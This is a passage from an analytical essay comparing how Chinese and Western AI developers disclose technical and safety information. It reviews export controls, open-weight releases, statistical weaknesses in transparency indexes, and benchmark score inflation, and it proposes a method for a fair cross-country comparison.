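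A Beijing engineering professor, Liu Wei, described the recent changes to Ma as "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems" rather than a retreat from open source. Since Ma's article appeared in the state press, this is partly a defence of Chinese companies. But Liu's explanation will be easy to check in M4's case. If MiniMax publishes the weights in early 2027 along with the outside testers' results, the delay will have increased safety disclosure without reducing openness much. If it keeps postponing the weights while sales of access grow, the commercial explanation becomes more likely.

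### What Beijing might do

Governments may overrule developers' decisions about publishing. Popa (2026) reported in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that Chinese officials were considering restricting foreign access to the country's best open models in July. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued publicly that security in AI comes from openness, not barriers. His company, now called Z.ai, depends on open models for much of its reputation, so he had a stake in the outcome. Policy analysts interviewed by Shen (2026) in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* thought regulation might change soon because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had come so near the frontier.

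The draft export controls of 16 October turned out milder than that. They list 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

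The exemption protects past disclosure and gives developers a small incentive to publish early, since a method described in a paper no longer needs a licence. New releases are less secure. If the final rules treat the first publication of a model as an export, it would still need a simplified licence, and officials could delay the release without formally banning it. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The government has so far been accommodating. Nine days after the draft came out, state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax could take their models abroad, according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

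Webster doubts that Beijing would restrict open models for fear of dissidents, who would still have to organise on closely monitored platforms and might need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run the best models. He thinks the government would more plausibly act if open models threatened Chinese interests through cyberattacks. When he wrote in August, American and British government testers had found recent Chinese models well behind in offensive hacking. M4 and MIM suggest that this reason for tolerating open models may be weakening.

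### Western companies return to open weights

If companies publish more because they are behind, trailing Western companies should do so too, and two recent releases fit that explanation. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). On 1 December Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85% (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). Being 20 points behind gives Amazon good reason to compete on price and access.

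These releases restore openness, but only part of the technical disclosure that Western developers once provided. Anyone can find the number of layers in either model's files, but not the token count, the training compute or the experiments that failed. A return to the standard of GPT-3 or LLaMA would require technical reports with those details. Mistral's low score on the 2025 Transparency Index is not encouraging, although it was for a closed model.

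Other Western cases fit the catch-up explanation less well. OpenAI was at the frontier in 2020 when it published nearly everything about GPT-3 except the weights, and so was Google with PaLM in 2022. Being ahead did not make either company secretive until a good language model was worth billions of dollars. C in the formula above depends on market size as well as on g. Meta also fits poorly, because it was clearly behind after Llama 4, yet reports suggested that its next flagship might be proprietary, as Luong notes.

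Chinese models moved much closer to the frontier in 2025, yet their licences became more permissive. Alibaba had limited some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek's licence for V3 restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the more capable Qwen3 and R1 came with licences that allow almost any use.

### What would decide between the explanations

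If the catch-up explanation is right, the same developer should disclose less each time it moves closer to the frontier and more when it falls back, whether it is Chinese, American or French. One could test this by recording how many months each flagship trailed the best model at release and how many of the six items its developer disclosed, using the list applied earlier to GPT-3 and its successors. Comparing each company with itself over time would control for lasting differences in company culture. The test should record weight releases separately, because DeepSeek's new policy ties them to how close a model is to the frontier. Fewer weight releases could therefore reflect caution about risks, but caution would be a much weaker explanation for withholding token counts or training methods.

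It may be some time before we can tell whether Chinese developers publish out of a settled norm or as a strategy for catching up. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* puts open models about six months behind the closed frontier and finds that the gap is widening. As long as that continues, both explanations predict that Chinese developers will keep publishing, so another detailed report from DeepSeek or Moonshot would do little to settle the question. If a Chinese company took the lead and still explained how it had done so, that would be strong evidence for the norm.

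## How comparisons across countries can mislead

On the 2025 Transparency Index, American companies averaged 43 points out of 100 and Chinese companies averaged 29. Much of this gap depends on which companies the Stanford team scored and which of them helped. Wan and colleagues published the Chinese average and an American average that excludes IBM. The other averages below are original calculations from the 13 published totals.

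### Two Chinese companies

| Companies compared with Alibaba and DeepSeek | Average | Lead over the Chinese average of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| All nine American companies | 43.0 | 14.0 |
| American companies without IBM | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| American companies without IBM and Writer | 31.4 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | 33.4 | 4.4 |
| The same five and Mistral | 30.8 | 1.8 |

IBM scored 95 and Writer 72, so removing them takes away most of the lead. Removing them just because they scored well would be wrong, as would dropping the two lowest American scorers, xAI and Midjourney, which would raise the American average to 51. A better reason to exclude IBM and Writer is that they don't make frontier models, but that also rules out Amazon and the image company Midjourney. The last row therefore gives the fairest comparison for frontier developers, and its lead of 1.8 points is far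 too small to be meaningful.

Even the full 14-point lead could be due to chance. If nationality had nothing to do with disclosure, the two Chinese scores would amount to a random draw of two from the eleven American and Chinese scores. Of the 55 possible pairs, 15 average 29 or less, so a Chinese average this low would occur 27% of the time. Nationality accounts for less than 6% of the variance among the eleven scores, and the rest comes from differences between companies in the same country.

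Including one more Chinese company could have changed the result. If Z.ai had answered the Stanford team and scored 40, the Chinese average would have risen to 32.7, above the American average with IBM and Writer excluded.

The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, also had very similar results, with the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators. Both earned points on 23 indicators, DeepSeek alone on another nine, and Alibaba alone on another three. This similarity is weak evidence of a national approach to disclosure, since xAI and Midjourney also matched on 88 indicators, mostly because neither disclosed much.

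*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, has a somewhat larger sample. Its 18 American models average 28.4 out of 42 for transparency, while its 16 European and five Chinese models both average 25.6. *MÖVE* advises caution because the groups are small and uneven. It reports a standard deviation of 3.0 points for large companies and 5.7 for smaller providers. By a rough calculation from those figures, the American lead of 2.8 points over the Chinese models is only 1.0 to 1.8 standard errors, which is not enough to rule out chance. The evidence is weaker still if several models come from one developer, since they tend to share a documentation style.

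### Companies that wrote their own reports

Companies that wrote their own reports for the Index averaged 54 points, while those that left the work to the Stanford team averaged 25. Six of the nine American companies wrote their own, but neither Chinese company did.

| | Wrote its own report | Stanford team compiled the report |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | 52.2 (six companies) | 24.7 (three companies) |
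| Chinese companies | none | 29.0 (two companies) |

Among the companies that didn't write a report, the Chinese ones score higher on average than the American ones. Their average of 29 is also higher than the average of 23 for all four non-Chinese companies in this group, Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The overall American lead therefore becomes a Chinese lead of four to six points when only companies that didn't write a report are compared.

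This doesn't prove that Chinese companies disclose more. Without Midjourney, the average of the other companies rises to 26. Anthropic and DeepSeek are even more comparable because both commented on their draft scores, and Anthropic scored 14 points higher. These comparisons are as unreliable as the one they correct, because each involves so few companies.

Writing its own report could help a company in more ways than letting it add unpublished facts. The team gave companies that wrote reports a template with example answers, and Wan and colleagues found that almost every IBM answer followed the examples' format. A company could also earn a point for information it didn't have by naming the supplier or customer that did. Only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point on about 33 of the 100 indicators. About 20 of those indicators concern the resources used to build a model,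 so the effect is greatest for technical disclosure.

Companies that agree to take part are probably more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as terms of use or downloadable weights. Companies with their own reports earned an average of 4.6 of the six points (77%), and the others earned 3.5 (58%). This difference is much smaller than on the Index as a whole, so both prior openness and taking part seem to raise scores.

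Removing the effect of participation completely would also be a mistake, because Stanford publishes the reports, so a company that reveals its training cost in one has disclosed it to everybody. But the total is misleading as a measure of what companies publish on their own initiative. This problem grew worse in 2025, when the share of invited companies that agreed to write a report fell to 30%, from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM.

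### Nationality and open weights

Both Chinese companies had open-weight models, and the Stanford team scored no closed Chinese developer. The results therefore leave one of four groups empty.

| | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| American | 63.0 (IBM, Meta) | 37.3 (seven companies) |
| Chinese | 29.0 (Alibaba, DeepSeek) | no company scored |

The total scores can't separate the effect of nationality from that of open weights. Assuming that open weights have the same effect in both countries gives an estimate for a closed Chinese company, but it depends too heavily on one unusual company, IBM, to be useful. Among the American companies, the open ones scored 25.7 points more than the closed ones. Subtracting this from the Chinese average gives a closed Chinese company about 3 points, which would be the lowest score in the Index's history. Without IBM, Meta is the only open American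 company in the calculation, open weights are associated with a score 6.3 points lower, and the estimate rises to 35.

DeepSeek disclosed more about its model's design than OpenAI did, but the data don't support calling this a difference between China and the United States.

Baidu might have filled the empty group, since its flagship was still closed in May 2025, the date used for choosing models. But it declined to take part. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max could fill the group in a future edition.

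Differences in business models also skew the comparison. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, probably because business customers ask about data sources and risks. Alibaba and DeepSeek serve both consumers and businesses. The four American companies that also do so, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, averaged 34 points, so comparing only companies with similar customers cuts the American lead from 14 points to five.

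### Language and Western institutions

The Stanford team searched mainly in English and through Google. Such a search may miss documents that are public on a Chinese company's website and easy for a Chinese customer to find.

Wan and colleagues took precautions against this problem. A Chinese-speaking author read the non-English material and ran an extra round of searches for both Chinese companies. Four outside experts helped the team contact companies in China. The team still warned that the American lead on usage data, social impact and accountability might partly reflect how hard the Chinese information was to find.

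Their test of an AI search agent suggests that the warning was justified for Alibaba. The agent found more than the human team on 16 of the 100 indicators, and the team found more than the agent on another 16. The average company had 21 such differences in total. Of the agent's 16 finds, 14 concerned how people use the model, which is also where the Chinese companies scored worst. The team added all the relevant finds to Alibaba's report, so Alibaba lost no points over them. But when two searches of the same company differ this much, both probably missed other information. Three missed points per Chinese company would be enough to lift the Chinese average above the average for American companies other than IBM and Writer.

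Some indicators presuppose Western institutions, a problem that better searching can't fix. Several points depend on a bug bounty, legal protection for outside researchers, protection for whistleblowers or commitments to a government. Wan and colleagues, who all worked in the United States, acknowledged that Chinese companies may coordinate with their government in other ways. For example, CAICT, the state-linked institute, published test results for Alibaba and DeepSeek models in July 2025. Yet both companies scored zero on post-deployment monitoring, which includes a point for disclosing how a developer works with government on evaluations. The zero is defensible because the companies did not publish the results themselves, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no government body had tested the models.

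Some of these indicators are still worth keeping. For example, a researcher in Berlin who finds a flaw in DeepSeek's model needs to know whether the company might sue her, regardless of what is customary in Hangzhou. The best solution is to ask what the information is for, such as protecting researchers, and to accept any document that serves that purpose.

### Releases, flagships and users

SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 Chinese models, or 3.6%. This is a share of releases, and it would probably be very different if it covered only flagship models or weighted each model by its number of users.

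Suppose a company releases one flagship model and 19 small variants, and publishes safety results only for the flagship, which 90% of its customers use. Its disclosure rate is 5% if we count releases, 100% if we count flagships and 90% if we weight models by customers. A competitor that releases two models and publishes safety results for one of them has a rate of 50% by release. Counting releases makes the competitor look ten times better, even if the model it left undocumented is its flagship.

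The published 3.6% is consistent with a wide range of flagship shares. If each of the nine companies had released six flagships since 2021, there would have been 54. The flagship share would then be 57% if all 31 results were for flagships, and zero if none were.

Counts of a developer's models vary widely by source. China's official registry has one entry each for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, although their developers have released many models under each name. Hugging Face can instead list a single release many times, in different sizes, formats and compressed copies. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026), a study of models that write code, started with 1,365 repositories and ended with 26 models, mainly because it took only one from each release.

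Another approach is to count only notable models. Fudan University cites the 2026 edition of the AI Index Report, a separate annual survey, which lists 95 such models from 2025. Developers released 80 of them (84%) without the training code. In the Transparency Index, 12 of 13 companies (92%) didn't provide this code. Counting models instead of companies makes little difference here because hardly any developer publishes its training code. It matters far more for safety results, which companies publish for some models and not for others.

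Weighting by users would be better for judging the effect on the public, but no company in the Index published detailed usage figures. People sometimes use activity on Hugging Face instead. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that most new fine-tuned models there since early 2025 build on Chinese ones. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task, and people can upload the result only if they have the model's weights. Claude's weights are not public, so it would count for almost nothing by this measure, however many people use it.

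### Equal points

Each of the 100 indicators is worth one point, so a company earns as much for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 companies do, as for stating how much compute it used in training, which only IBM and Writer do. Few people would consider these two facts equally important, so equal points are less neutral than they look. The ranking also depends only on the indicators where companies differ, so the point for terms of use has no effect on it.

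Modest changes to the weights have little effect on the overall result. Giving each of the 15 larger topics the same weight, regardless of its number of indicators, raises the average of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from 34 to 37 and the Chinese average from 29 to 31. The four companies' lead grows by less than one point. Only weighting technical or safety disclosure much more heavily makes a large difference, as the earlier topic scores showed.

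*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses a scale that favors safety disclosures. It gives safety evaluations 25% of the total, critical risks 20%, and a model's hardware, software and energy use 5% combined. A test of child safety counts as much as a description of the model's architecture. The paper places xAI among the best developers, at about 80%, whereas the Stanford team gave it 14 out of 100.

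The weights given to each topic can't fully explain this large difference. xAI earned no points for risks on the Transparency Index, so if that topic had counted for 45% of the total, xAI could have scored at most 55 out of 100. The rest of the difference must come from what the researchers examined and how strictly they judged it.

The Stanford team scored Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the model card for the later Grok 4.1, which discusses refusals and resistance to attack at length. Mamirov and colleagues also had three AI models search the web and vote on whether each subject was "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". A substantial passage about jailbreaks could earn full marks under this method, whereas the Stanford team awarded its point for risk evaluation only if the developer disclosed measured results. Two "transparency" scores can therefore differ by more than 60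 points even if neither team made an error.

### Which documents the auditors read

A model card may contain little information but link to a detailed technical report. To measure how much this matters, Xu and colleagues scored the evidence on 20 subjects related to the ethical sourcing of models, including consent, licensing, workers' pay and energy use. Each subject received a score from 0 to 5. A bare mention earned 1, and a 5 required something a reader could check, such as a figure or a named document.

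The 26 models averaged 1.77 when the researchers read only the model cards, and 2.82 when they also read the documents that the cards and their metadata referred to. The table gives the results for the study's six model families from frontier developers, three Western and three Chinese.

| Model family | Model card only | With the referenced documents |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma (Google) | 2.35 | 2.60 |
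| Code Llama (Meta) | 2.15 | 3.55 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 0.87 | 2.13 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 1.15 | 2.10 |
| DeepSeek | 1.12 | 2.20 |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Qwen scores higher than gpt-oss when auditors read only the model cards, and very slightly lower when they also follow the references. Across the three model families on each side, following the references increases the Western lead from 0.67 to 0.96 points. The lead would probably have grown more if the reference-finding software hadn't missed CodeGemma's technical report.

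Every model in the study has open weights, so this comparison avoids mixing open Chinese models with closed Western ones. That makes the Western lead interesting, but the study mostly covers subjects other than the details of size and design on which Chinese developers do well. The models also range from Code Llama, released in 2023, to Kimi K2.7 Code, released in 2026, so age could explain some of the difference.

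References can also lead auditors to the wrong document. The cards for two older Qwen models link to code pages that Alibaba has since renamed and that now describe Qwen3. A label on DeepSeek-Coder-V2 points to an earlier paper on a different model. Among Western models, the largest StarCoder2 model got credit for carbon emissions figures that the paper gives for the two smaller ones. Leaving out the misdirected Qwen and DeepSeek references lowers the overall average by only about 0.02 points, but an error like this could easily decide a close comparison between two developers.

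The choice of documents can reverse a trend. Xu and colleagues looked for large changes in disclosure between successive releases of the same model family. They found 14 declines and 7 improvements when they looked only at the cards, but 7 declines and 16 improvements when they included the referenced documents. Developers who seem to have become more secretive may therefore have just moved the information to another document.

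Some auditors deliberately give less credit for information outside the system card. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit of how well outsiders can check a model's written reasoning, may give only a "partial" mark for a result in a research paper. This rule is sensible if the aim is to have the information in one standard place. The audit covers only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If the rule were applied to Chinese developers, who usually publish technical reports instead of system cards, they would lose credit for the format as well as for missing information.

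### Whether the published figures are accurate

A developer that publishes a false figure has disclosed less than its disclosure score suggests. The best evidence concerns capability benchmarks. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compares 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval: 3.5 to 6.6).

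The difference in score inflation between American and Chinese developers was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). If both inflated their scores equally, a difference at least this large would appear by chance 29% of the time. This is good evidence against Chinese companies being uniquely unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the two groups are equally accurate. The study covered 447 models and 291 benchmarks, or about 130,000 possible combinations, and the researchers could check roughly one in 670.

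A developer can report a higher score than an independent tester without being dishonest. Developers know which instructions and settings suit their own model, and they may allow it more attempts.

If two developers inflate their scores by the same amount, the gap between their reported scores is still accurate. Suppose an American model would get 70% in an independent test and a Chinese model 68%, and each developer reports five points more. The American model still leads by two points, 75 to 73. But if someone compares the Chinese developer's own figure with the independent result for the American model, the Chinese model appears to lead by 73 to 70. SPAR estimates the American lead in frontier capabilities at between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the method, so an error of this kind could hide much of that lead or create a false Chinese lead.

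Besides inflating scores, developers can mislead by leaving out benchmarks on which their model did badly. SPAR's method can only check reported scores, so it can't detect omissions like those CAISI found in DeepSeek's V4 report.

It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to disclosure about training or safety. A developer gains customers by reporting a high score in mathematics, but it may gain as much by understating its training costs or how often jailbreaks succeed. Outsiders can at least check DeepSeek's training figures for V3 against one another, while Western developers that withhold such figures avoid the risk of anyone finding an error.

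### A specification for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would follow these rules:

1. Include all 14 developers from the two groups compared here (six Western and eight Chinese), whether or not they cooperate. This is a complete count of the chosen groups, so no random sampling is involved. Each company still makes a large difference, because one Western developer changes its group's share by 17 percentage points and one Chinese developer by 12.5.
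2. Choose each developer's most capable public model on a fixed date, before looking at any documents. If that model is closed, also score the developer's best open one. OpenAI and Alibaba would then each appear in both groups, which would help to separate the effect of open weights from that of nationality.
3. Score what was public on the day of release and again 90 days later. To test for an inversion, apply the same items to archived documents for the leading models of 2020 to 2023.
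4. Use about 20 specific facts, such as the number of training tokens or the results of a biological-weapons test. Half should concern technical disclosure and half safety disclosure.
5. Have people who read both English and Chinese spend the same amount of time on each developer. They should follow every link in the model card, search company websites in both languages and confirm that each document describes the right model.
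6. Record anything that a company supplies only after the researchers ask for it in a separate column.
7. Translate the relevant passages into one language and remove the names of companies and models. Two people, one from each country, should then score every item independently. They might still recognise some models, but a famous name would influence them less.
8. Publish the gap for each fact and show open and closed models separately. Anyone who wants a total can choose the weights, and should show how far they would have to change before the other side came out ahead.
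9. Ask an independent laboratory to repeat a random selection of the published test results, with the same number from each country.

Scoring 20 facts for 14 flagship models at two dates takes 560 judgments, less than half the 1,300 the Stanford team made in 2025. The extra open models and archived documents would add several hundred more.
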